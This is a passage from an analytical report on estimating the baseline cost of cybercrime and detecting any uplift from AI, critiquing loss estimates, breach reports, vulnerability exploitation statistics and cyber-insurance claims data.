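The headline figure still holds if 30% is right, because Lukosiute and colleagues round the individual losses to $200 billion anyway. If 14% is right, the total is nearly 50% larger. Correcting one cell in a table can therefore change the baseline by more than any plausible effect of a single AI model.

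A more serious problem is that the division applies shares of incidents, 30% and 14%, to a sum of money. This assumes that the missing crimes cost about as much each as the six in the survey, but they cost far more. In the FBI's 2025 data, the average complaint about investment fraud, which the survey did not cover, involved $118,500, compared with $8,900 for non-payment or non-delivery. Lukosiute and colleagues concede that weighting by money may be more correct, which is why the table includes the last row.

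But 5.4% is probably too low, partly because its denominator includes some crimes against businesses. The survey also implies about $10 billion a year in card and bank fraud across the United States, while the FBI received complaints of $283 million in card and cheque fraud in 2025, less than 3% of that. The categories do not match exactly, but an obvious reason for the gap is that people whose cards are misused call the bank rather than the FBI. Complaints therefore understate the share of losses that the six crimes represent. The survey was supposed to avoid the biases of complaint data, but the last step of the calculation reintroduces them.

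Card and bank fraud also accounts for 78% of the $49. About 1.1% of respondents, or roughly 108 people, reported losing money to it. Some of them may have got their money back later, as bank customers often do. The survey predates much of the growth in cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, according to the FBI.

As a check, Lukosiute and colleagues estimate how much scam compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere earn. They assume 370,000 to 500,000 workers with monthly quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 each, which gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year. Quotas probably serve to threaten workers as much as to forecast revenue, so this range is likely far too high. A second calculation uses the ransoms that bosses demand for releasing workers, assuming a boss would ask for about what a worker earns him, and gives at most $35 billion. They suspect the true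 figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion. Since compounds are only one part of the fraud business, this range makes an estimate of $200 billion for all individual losses plausible but doesn't narrow it much.

### Defence spending and the sum

Three market research firms, whose methods are not public, estimated global spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business estimate already includes, so they count only half of it as defence, a share they acknowledge is an assumption.

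The complaint data offer a rough check on the sum. They cover only direct losses, so they should be compared with the direct part of the survey estimate, which is about $275 billion ($200 billion for individuals and about $75 billion for businesses). Without any correction for under-reporting, the FBI's 2024 total scales to $63 billion worldwide. The two agree if complaints capture about 23% of the money lost. That share is quite plausible, since 10% of victims complain and those with larger losses are more likely to report them to the FBI. The check supports the estimate only weakly, because several other combinations of figures would also fit.

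$500 billion is therefore a reasonable central estimate, and it can be trusted as an order of magnitude. It is better than competing estimates mainly because its flaws are visible. The 90% interval is about as wide as it should be, though its upper end looks less reliable than its lower end because of how the results change when individual losses are weighted by amount.

### Where the trillions come from

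Cybersecurity Ventures' *Global Cybercrime Damage Cost Predictions in USD, 2025 to 2031* (2025) puts global cybercrime damage in 2025 at $10.5 trillion, 21 times the GovAI estimate. On that baseline, an increase of less than 1% would add $100 billion.

RAND, a US research institute, published the most elaborate of the large estimates in 2018. Its three models give totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The abstract, as quoted in Schneier (2018), *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*, equates the highest total with 32.4% of GDP and describes the results as "highly sensitive to input parameters". That total is implausible, because the loss of a third of the world's output to crime every year would be obvious without a survey.

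The models measure the value that attacks could destroy. *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (Dreyer, 2018) describes RAND's accompanying tool as identifying "the value at risk by country and industry sector". RAND calls this value financial exposure, which is different from the exposure used to turn a count into a rate. The value at risk is also different from the losses in a typical year. For example, the houses in a town may be worth $1 billion, all of which residents could lose to fire, but in a typical year they lose only the cost of the few houses that burn.

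Lukosiute and colleagues trace how each model arrives at the value of the town. The first model uses a study of about 50 Dutch companies to estimate the share of assets that attackers could reach and the share of those that an attack would destroy. It then adds the effects on other industries, but never multiplies by the probability that an attack happens. The second model also leaves out this probability. Its total is more than ten times the first model's because it treats all assets as vulnerable, which would include a cornfield in RAND's own example.

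The third model takes about 900 real incidents between 2005 and 2015, calculates the fraction of revenue each victim lost, and applies that fraction to the output of the victim's whole industry. If one retailer lost 2% of its revenue in a breach, the model in effect assumes that all retailers lose 2%. But incidents enter such a database because they were unusually expensive, and most retailers had no such breach that year. RAND's researchers were not trying to estimate realised losses, and their models may be useful for exploring worst cases, but it is a mistake to quote the results as the annual cost of cybercrime.

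### The uplift needed to reach a threshold

Rearranging the basic relation gives the proportional uplift that would add a given amount of harm:

uplift needed = added harm ÷ baseline harm

The 20% that would add $100 billion holds only for the central estimate, because the uncertainty in the baseline carries straight through:

| Added harm per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
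|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

To add $100 billion in harm, AI would have to double cybercrime if the low end of the interval is right, but increase it by only 10% if the high end is right. Showing that each increase is plausible would require quite different evidence. A doubling would probably take new kinds of attack or many new criminals, whereas Lukosiute and colleagues argue that existing methods could produce a 20% increase just by becoming more efficient.

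The 20% figure also depends on defence spending rising in step with crime, which might not happen, at least at first. If criminals steal more while security budgets stay the same, the relevant baseline is the $400 billion of direct and response costs, and the uplift needed is 25%. Alternatively, companies frightened by a new model could spend far more on security before anyone commits a crime with it. Total costs would then rise even if the number of attacks fell, and a developer would have to decide whether to count the extra spending as harm from misuse.

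### Why the total cannot show the uplift

A 20% change can be detected even in an estimate whose interval spans a factor of ten, because an unknown error that stays constant cancels out when one year is divided by another. If exactly one victim in ten complained every year, complaints would grow at the same rate as crime, even if nobody knew the proportion.

The trouble is that neither the errors nor the crime stay constant. If the share of victims who complain rises from 10% to 12%, complaints go up by 20% with no additional crime. The FBI's totals since 2020 also show how much the series moves for all reasons together:

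| Year | Reported losses | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Every annual rise exceeded 20%. The two largest came before or around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI can explain little of them. The growth rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so an AI effect of 20 points in a single year would look like an ordinary fluctuation. Growth has slowed since 2022, but this does not rule out an AI effect, because growth might have been even slower without AI.

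The British survey's method is comparatively stable, but its results are subject to sampling error. Between the last two editions, the share of affected businesses with a negative outcome rose from 16% to 19%. That is a relative increase of 19%, almost exactly the uplift that would add $100 billion if it applied to all cybercrime. DSIT describes the two results as consistent, so a real increase of that size could be indistinguishable from sampling error. The survey would also miss any increase in the cost of the worst attacks, because it no longer reports the mean.

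The two series also move in different directions. The share of British businesses that noticed a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% and then stayed there, and the share reporting ransomware dropped from 3% to 1% in the latest edition. Losses reported to the FBI kept climbing. The series measure different crimes in different countries, so both may be right. An analyst could find evidence for or against an effect of AI on cybercrime, depending on which series they chose.

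Even an exact annual total of cybercrime losses would not show how much AI contributed, because losses also depend on cryptocurrency prices, police operations, the spread of scam compounds and how well companies defend themselves, and there is no record of what losses would have been without AI. Smaller effects can't be detected in totals this large. Rounding the business estimate from $176 billion to $200 billion adds $24 billion, which is more than twice the middle threshold in the table and 24 times the lowest.

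An increase caused by AI would be easier to detect in narrower categories of cybercrime. If AI doubled the losses from a type of fraud that costs $20 billion a year, the world total would rise by only 4%, but anyone who tracked that type consistently might well see the change. To attribute it to AI, they would need other evidence, such as the FBI's new label for AI-related complaints or the indicators that Lukosiute and colleagues propose for an expert panel to review.

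## Reading breach reports and vulnerability exploitation statistics

Break-ins through software flaws are a sensible place to look for any increase in cybercrime from AI, because AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting such flaws. The main records of these break-ins are breach reports and vulnerability statistics. People often mistakenly quote percentages from both as risks.

### How a case gets into Verizon's dataset

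The best-known breach report comes from the American telecoms company Verizon. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, in which an unauthorised person definitely obtained data. Almost a hundred organisations supply cases, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, and Verizon adds its own investigations and incidents that have become public. It converts all the cases into a common format that records who attacked, what they did, which systems they hit and what damage resulted.

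Verizon's dataset includes only cases with a confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and at least one known type of attack. Each case normally needs at least seven details recorded across 34 fields, although confirmed breaches can have fewer. Verizon excludes attacks on individuals unless an organisation also suffered a loss, so the dataset leaves out most of the investment fraud that makes up a large share of the FBI's totals.

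Verizon calls this a "sample of convenience", and its makeup depends on who contributes data. For the 2026 edition, the company recruited more contributors and collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs. The record number of breaches in the report is therefore not evidence that breaches are increasing. The bulk collection may also explain some of the rise in ransomware's share of breaches, from 44% to 48%.

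Verizon acknowledges three sources of error. Random sampling error is the smallest, at no more than 0.9 percentage points for breaches. Sampling bias arises because some cases, such as publicly disclosed ones, reach Verizon more easily than others, such as classified ones. Verizon warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples of it are plentiful. It also acknowledges confirmation bias, since its analysts search the whole dataset for patterns and have no separate data to test them on. The 0.9-point margin covers only random error, so the percentages are much less certain than they look.

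Missing details also affect the percentages. Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured, so a breach with an unknown detail drops out of any percentage that depends on that detail. The 48% ransomware figure covers 19,550 breaches, but Verizon knew the general type of attack in 22,624. The ransomware share would be 41% if none of the other 3,074 breaches involved ransomware and 55% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but an analyst who uses the 48% should check how many cases it leaves out, because the gap is much larger for some details. For example, Verizon knew the specific kind of system that attackers hit in only 9,723 breaches.

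### Why 48% is not the chance of being hit

In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against taking the 48% as their own probability of a ransomware attack. An attack enters the dataset only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, it met the eligibility rules and a contributor had access to it. The dataset therefore leaves out failed attacks, undiscovered breaches and companies that had no incidents that year.

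Suppose a country has 10,000 companies, and 200 of them each have one breach that ends up in the dataset. If 96 of those breaches involve ransomware, its share of breaches is 48%, but fewer than 1% of companies had a recorded ransomware breach. If twice as many companies have each kind of breach the next year, the share stays at 48% while the risk doubles. Verizon has counts of breaches but not of the companies that could have had one, so nobody can turn its figures into a rate.

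Even as an estimate of ransomware's share of breaches, 48% may be far off. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims and often to the public, whereas spies try to stay hidden. If ransomware made up only 20% of all breaches, but a ransomware breach was 3.7 times as likely as any other to reach Verizon, ransomware would still make up 48% of the dataset.

The percentages are more useful for questions that already assume a successful attack. The ransomware baseline for small companies used two such percentages, assuming that 29% of gangs enter through a software flaw and that 30% of victims pay. Verizon's results are close to these assumptions. It found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, although that figure covers all kinds of breaches and victims of all sizes, and that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. Gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay,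 so a dataset that relied on those lists would overstate how often victims refuse. Verizon's ransom figure of $139,875 can't be used to check the model's $550,000, because the first is a median and the second is a mean.

### How 31% became a story about AI

The 31% was up from 20% a year earlier, and software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 editions. Credentials fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon began to count pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, as a separate way in. Without that change, credentials would have stood at 16%. Attackers also use stolen credentials later in a break-in, and credentials are still ahead, at 39%, if use at any stage is counted.

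None of these figures measures AI use. The 31% is the share of breaches in which the first known step was exploiting a flaw, regardless of whether a person or an AI found the flaw or wrote the exploit. The confusion seems to have begun with Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which put the 31% in bold beside the words "in an AI world". The release also said that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws within hours.

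News sites reported this as a finding about AI. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* ran under the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches", which implies that AI helped with every one of these attacks. CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials, which implies that AI discovered every one of the flaws. Verizon's incident data don't support either claim.

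Attackers' use of AI would be hard to identify from breach incidents, and Verizon's researchers themselves wondered whether victims could notice it at all. The report's evidence on that use comes from a separate analysis of accounts that Anthropic had acted against, which describes what attackers asked one company's models to do. The incident data also stop in October 2025, before the models that caused most of the alarm in 2026, as the press release acknowledges.

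AI could still be behind the rise from 20% to 31%, but the report offers more ordinary explanations. Verizon examined data from more than 13,000 organisations on flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. The typical organisation had 16 of these to fix in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers would therefore have found more unpatched flaws even without any new skills. The bulk collection also matters, because a gang that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to the same category.

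### What counts as a flaw

The basic unit of vulnerability statistics is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. A flaw gets one when an authorised organisation, often the software's maker, gives it a number and publishes a description. Nobody has to show that the flaw is dangerous or that anyone has attacked it.

On 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for the year so far, as Cornelißen reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In mid-2026, a forecast from FIRST, an international association of security teams, still put the year's total at only about 66,000, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026).

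VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). That is the company's judgment, since most records do not state how the flaw was found. VulnCheck is probably right that AI has raised the count, but other factors have raised it too. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs and a growing number of security advisories on GitHub, the code-sharing site. More organisations can also issue CVE numbers now. An analyst can partly allow for that by comparing only organisations that issued numbers in both years, and Epoch AI's public dataset, *Cyber vulnerabilities*, breaks down the counts by reporting organisation.

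The additional flaws also seem to be less severe on average. According to Trend Micro, the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the total doubled over the same period, the number of critical flaws stayed about the same.

### What counts as an exploited flaw

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (the KEV list). To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Published attack code is not enough. Private companies keep their own, longer lists. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 CISA added 245 flaws to its list and VulnCheck added 884 to its own.

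VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives 495 newly exploited flaws for the first half of 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for the same six months and notes that CISA listed 82. Google's narrower count, of flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period, had reached 141 by the end of August, as Greig reported in *Google* (2026).

| Catalogue | Newly exploited flaws in 2025 | In 2026 | Change in monthly pace |
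|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 495 by the end of June | up 12% |
| CISA | 245 | 82 by the end of June | down 33% |
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | up 67% |
| Flashpoint | not given | 239 by the end of June | |

An analyst could therefore report a sharp rise, a slight rise or a sharp fall in exploitation, depending on which respectable source they used. The lists differ because their maintainers look in different places and require different evidence. CISA focuses on software that matters to the US government, while a third of VulnCheck's additions in early 2026 affected content management systems, mostly through WordPress plugins.

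A catalogue of exploited flaws can depend heavily on its publisher's own research. In November 2026, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, and put deliberately vulnerable copies of the software online as decoys. Attacks began the next day. Baines reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (2026) that VulnCheck then automatically added all eight flaws that attackers tried, six of them new, to its own list of exploited flaws. CISA had listed none of them. The attacks were real, and an estimated 100,000 medical providers use the software, but the year's totals of disclosed and exploited flaws would both have been lower without VulnCheck's work.

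### Prediction scores and exploit code

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which scores every published CVE record. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* defines the score as the modelled probability of exploitation within the next 30 days. The model learns from past attacks and from features of each flaw, such as the type of software and whether attack code is public.

Because the scores are probabilities, an analyst can add them to forecast how many flaws attackers will use. If 10,000 flaws each have a score of 0.2%, the expected number used in the next month is about 20. The analyst can then check this forecast against what happens, which a severity rating does not allow. However, the score refers to exploitation anywhere, so a flaw with a score of 90% poses no direct danger to a company that doesn't run the software, and a company that does run it may still escape attack.

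AI may also be making public exploit code a less reliable signal for such predictions. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025 and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits became common for high-profile flaws in 2026. Peterson's team most often rejected repositories because they contained no exploit. Even working code often goes unused. Flashpoint found public or functional exploit code for about 4,100 (19%) of the 21,667 flaws it collected in early 2026, but recorded attacks on 239.

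Verizon tried a simpler prediction, based only on how recently attackers last used a flaw. In six years of data on about 1,000 flaws, it found that the probability of another attack within 30 days halves once a flaw has gone a month without one. It halves again at three months and once more at about nine. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. Verizon notes that this pattern rests on the assumption that attackers can maintain only a limited number of exploits at a time, a limit that AI could remove. If it did, attackers would return to old flaws more often, and the probability of another attack would fall more slowly over time. That would be a more specific sign of AI's effect than a rise in total exploitation, but it would not prove that AI was the cause.

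### How quickly attackers move

Estimates of the time from disclosure to exploitation range from hours to months. VulnCheck measures from the publication of the CVE record to the first evidence of exploitation, and its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average had dropped from 72 hours to 24. In VulnCheck's data, however, 61% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a month before anyone recorded an attack. An average of about a day is only possible if the analyst excludes most of these slow cases or counts from a later event, such as the release of attack code.

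VulnCheck's 40-day drop looks like evidence of faster attackers, but its own breakdown suggests another reading:

| Time from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years | 26% | 19% |

The share exploited within a month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, although somewhat fewer attacks came by the day of publication and somewhat more came in the weeks after it. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than two years old. A large increase in new flaws would have that effect even if attackers worked no faster than before, because they would be choosing from a younger set of flaws.

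To measure speed properly, an analyst would take all the flaws published in one period and follow them for a fixed time. VulnCheck has done this for the first 31 days.

### Did exploitation double in 2026?

Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's figure for the exploited share as a stable 1.4%. It is tempting to combine this with the doubled count of flaws:

2026: 1.4% × 100,222 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

2025: 1.4% × 48,150 ≈ 670 exploited flaws

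This calculation overstates the growth in exploitation. It implies that exploitation doubled along with disclosure, but the number of exploited flaws listed by VulnCheck rose by less than that, though still by a large amount. The count was 884 in 2025 and had reached 1,363 by mid-November 2026, an increase of 54%, or 78% if the pace continues to the end of December. The calculation's 2026 result is therefore about right, but its 2025 result is too low. Exploited flaws were 1.8% of those published in 2025, and the share has fallen since then.

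The 1.4% isn't really a share of the year's flaws either. At least 30% of the flaws in VulnCheck's list for early 2026 had been public for more than a year when attackers first used them, so they count in the numerator but not the denominator. Of the 884 flaws for 2025, 47.7% had CVE numbers from that year, which is about 420 flaws, or 0.9% of those published. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by disclosed ones, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which has inflated only the count of disclosed flaws.

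Reporting lag makes the recent numbers too low. Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 published flaws by the end of August, so about 40,000 of the year's total appeared in the ten or eleven weeks before mid-November. None of those had been public for 80 days, VulnCheck's median time to exploitation. In 2025, VulnCheck recorded 1.6 flaws that attackers took more than a month to exploit for every one they first used within a month of publication. More of the 2026 flaws will certainly turn out to have been exploited, and evidence of past attacks will keep arriving.

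VulnCheck's fixed 31-day window removes most of this problem. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Early exploitation therefore stayed roughly level through June 2026, even though disclosures rose. The ratios of exploited to disclosed flaws in VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) imply that disclosures grew from about 23,000 in the first half of 2025 to about 35,000 a year later, so the proportion exploited within 31 days fell from about 0.8% to just under 0.6%.

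The figures after June are less reassuring. If the November total uses the same definition as the half-year report, VulnCheck added 868 exploited flaws between 1 July and 13 November, or 6.4 a day, compared with 2.7 a day in the first half. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 by the end of August, so the jump seems to have come mostly in the autumn. Better detection may explain part of it, as the OpenEMR case suggests. VulnCheck concluded in the half-year report that the danger of AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but its data came from before the jump. Relying on that conclusion now would require repeating the 31-day comparison for flaws published since July.

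### When defenders find the flaws

The doubling argument also assumes that a newly published flaw is as likely to attract attackers as an older one was. There is good reason to doubt this. Much of the new volume comes from software makers searching their own products, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier. These flaws existed before anyone found them, so if the maker finds one first and customers install the fix, attackers lose an opportunity even though the count goes up.

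The weak point is installing patches. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixes, then attack systems that still run the old version. According to Greig, Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 to attacks on flaws that were already public, and think attackers may be using AI to compare versions faster. In Verizon's data for 2025, 35% of known exploited flaws were still open 28 days after a scan detected them. Harm could therefore rise for a while if defenders find more flaws and patches come out faster than organisations can install them.

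VulnCheck tested whether flaws that AI helped to find are more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which the company described as close to the overall rate of 1.4%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 1.3% is a true proportion of a particular group of flaws, while the 1.4% includes years-old flaws in its numerator. The closest equivalent is the 0.9% for flaws numbered in 2025, and by that comparison attackers seem somewhat more likely to exploit the AI-found ones. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.7% and 2.2%, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with a rate more than twice the 0.9%.

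The 1,061 flaws are also an unusual group because they include only those whose finders publicly credited AI, at most 3% of the flaws published in the half-year. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI will keep quiet about it, and if investigators later discover the attack, the flaw enters the statistics with no mention of AI. This comparison therefore covers mainly defenders' use of AI and provides little evidence about misuse.

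### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A model can be good at finding flaws without being good at turning them into working attacks, and the two abilities affect different statistics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, assessed the two separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its June review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to this model in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

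If that is right, the number of disclosed flaws is a poor guide to what changed. It tracks the finding of flaws, where the gain was uncertain, and barely reflects their exploitation, where the gain was clearer. These stages can produce very different counts. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its own programme to find flaws with the model. By the time of VulnCheck's half-year report, 126 of them had become CVE records and attackers had exploited one.

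If a model makes attackers better at exploiting flaws, the effect should appear first as faster and more frequent attacks on flaws that are already public, since an attacker can work from the patch instead of searching for a new flaw. Google's finding is consistent with this, though it does not establish that AI was the cause. Mythos Preview's result was seven months ahead of trend. If other models would have reached the same ability seven months later, the harm it could add is limited to roughly what attackers with access to it could do in that time.

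Estimating harm from a rise in exploited flaws requires knowing how many more victims there were, and the number of victims does not rise in fixed proportion to the number of exploited flaws. Attackers may use one flaw against a single embassy and another against thousands of companies. They may also step up their attacks without using any new flaws. In the year to February 2026, attackers used 991 of the flaws on CISA's list. They used nearly half of these almost every day, and four-fifths of the flaws used that often had been public since before 2024.

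The ransomware baseline estimated that a gang has a 0.60 chance of getting into a small company on each attempt. If new exploits made entry certain and nothing else changed, the number of successful attacks would rise by two-thirds. A larger increase would have to come from more gangs, more attempts or better results once inside, and a count of exploited flaws does not measure any of these.

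## Using insurance claims to estimate frequency and cost

Insurers know how many policies were in force and for how long, and what they paid for each attack. Among their own customers, they can therefore count both the companies that could have suffered a breach and the actual victims. Breach reports lack the first count, and vulnerability statistics lack the second.

An adjuster checks the invoices, bank records and forensic findings before an insurer pays, so claims data avoid some of the errors found in other sources. In one case from Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), a criminal announced on a forum that they had broken into an online retailer's customer database, which a count based on such announcements would have included as a breach. Investigators found that the attacker had only logged in to customer accounts with passwords stolen elsewhere, then mixed in old leaked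 data.

### Frequency and severity

Claim frequency is the number of claims per policy per year, and claim severity is the average cost per claim. Suppose an insurer has 2,000 policies in force all year and sells another 1,000 halfway through. Its exposure is 2,500 policy-years. If 50 claims cost it $5 million in total:

frequency = 50 ÷ 2,500 = 2% a year

severity = $5 million ÷ 50 = $100,000

expected cost = 2% × $100,000 = $2,000 per policy-year

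Claim frequency and average cost both matter, because they often move in opposite directions. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* covers the insurer's claims through December 2025. Among American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, claims fell from 15.16 per 100 policies in 2024 to 9.95 in 2025, while the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The cost per policy therefore rose by 31%, to about $441,000. Among companies with revenue under $100 million, claims became more frequent but cheaper, and the cost per policy fell by 24%. In both groups, an analyst using frequency alone would have been wrong about whether the cost per policy rose or fell.

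Three other insurers published comparable figures in 2026. Coalition (2026) reported an average loss of $116,000, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives the corresponding claims frequency. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) uses data from more than 100,000 policy-years since 2021, but reports frequency only as an index.

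| Insurer | Customers and period | Claims per 100 policies | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | US companies with revenue under $100 million, 2025 | 1.39 | $142,000 |
| Chubb | US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | 9.95 | $4.4 million |
| Coalition | More than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, 2025 | 1.54 | $116,000 |
| At-Bay | Mostly companies with revenue under $500 million, 2025 | index only | $221,000 |
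| Resilience | Companies with average revenue of $2.04 billion, first half of 2026 | 45.9 | $470,000, counting only claims with a loss |

Resilience's claim frequency is 30 times Coalition's, partly because its customers are much larger. It also counts claims that cost nothing. Only 3.4% of its claims had an incurred loss, meaning money the insurer had paid or set aside. That is about 1.6 claims with a loss per 100 policies over the six months. Before comparing two insurers, an analyst needs to know whether each one counts notifications or payments as claims.

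Many claims also don't involve a crime. American lawyers have been suing companies over tracking tools on their websites, and cyber policies often cover the cost. At-Bay's frequency index rose from 140 to 150 in 2025. Liability claims added 12 points, while other categories fell overall. Some of the lawsuits behind those claims followed real attacks, but about a third concerned a single Californian privacy law. Chubb likewise attributes much of the gap between American and European claims to litigation. An estimate of misuse should leave out the tracking lawsuits, because otherwise a change in the law will look like a rise in crime.

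### What claims leave out

Uninsured victims are the largest omission from claims data. GovAI estimates that individuals lose $200 billion a year, and commercial cyber policies cover almost none of this, so surveys of victims are still necessary. Insured companies may also differ from uninsured ones. Insurers turn away applicants with poor security, but companies that expect trouble are more eager to buy insurance, and it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

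Insurers also don't pay the whole loss. Policyholders pay everything below the deductible and may never report small incidents. One At-Bay customer's business interruption claim reached the policy's $5 million limit, although At-Bay thinks the actual cost was probably much higher. In fraud cases, thieves took $285,000 on average, while the average claim cost $123,000. Recovered money presumably explains part of the difference, and deductibles and limits explain the rest. A harm estimate should subtract the recovered money but include the losses that insurance didn't cover.

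Harm to outsiders often produces no claim. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to Chubb. The carmaker reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million, and even a claim for that entire sum would have covered only about a quarter of the estimated cost.

Claims data omit events that policies exclude, and the cost of recent claims is not yet final. Of At-Bay's ransomware claims from 2023 and 2024, 6% led to class actions, which can take years to settle. At-Bay therefore uses past experience to project each year's claims to their final cost, so its severity figure for 2025 is partly a forecast. Resilience reports the latest claims at their current cost and warns that it will rise.

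### Looking for AI in the claims

None of the figures in the table separates claims in which criminals used AI from other claims. Resilience comes closest to counting these claims. It found no losses from "AI-specific attack vectors", such as the misuse of AI agents, in the first half of 2026, and it states that no losses in its portfolio can be attributed to AI.

Yet Resilience also describes a client whose finance chief joined a Microsoft Teams call and heard the chief executive and a lawyer discuss an urgent acquisition. Both voices were AI clones, and the finance chief wired the money. Resilience had the bank recover the full amount, so the fraud caused no loss. It was still a successful misuse of AI, so it belongs in an estimate of frequency even though it adds nothing to severity.

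Resilience believes that AI's clearest effect so far has been to make deception more convincing, and it points to the share of losses from phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud, which rose from 17.7% to 85.3% in two years. But a share can rise because everything else fell. Multiplying Resilience's claim frequency, the proportion of claims with a loss and the average loss gives a rough cost per policy:

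| Half-year | Loss per policy | Share from deception | Deception loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $26,400 | 17.7% | $4,700 |
| Second half of 2024 | $25,200 | 41.3% | $10,400 |
| First half of 2025 | $19,300 | 46.9% | $9,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | $12,200 | 75.2% | $9,200 |
| First half of 2026 | $7,300 | 85.3% | $6,300 |

The share rose in every period, but the amount peaked in late 2024. Losses in the last row will grow as claims mature, perhaps by a lot. Much of the rise in the share happened because losses through suppliers fell from 81.5% of the total in early 2024 to 2.3% in early 2026. The figures are compatible with AI having made deception more expensive, but the 85.3% share is poor evidence for it.

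In a separate guide to AI risk, At-Bay (2026) "suspects" that AI contributed to the rise in successful fraud. The timing doesn't fit very well. With 2021 set at 100, the frequency of fraud claims reached 140 in 2022 and 158 in 2025. More than two-thirds of the increase had happened by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. The rise in the average theft, from $199,000 in 2023 to $285,000 in 2025, fits better, but averages like this are easily skewed.

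### IBM's breach-cost study

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, 43 times Coalition's average claim. It reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and that these cost $6 million on average.

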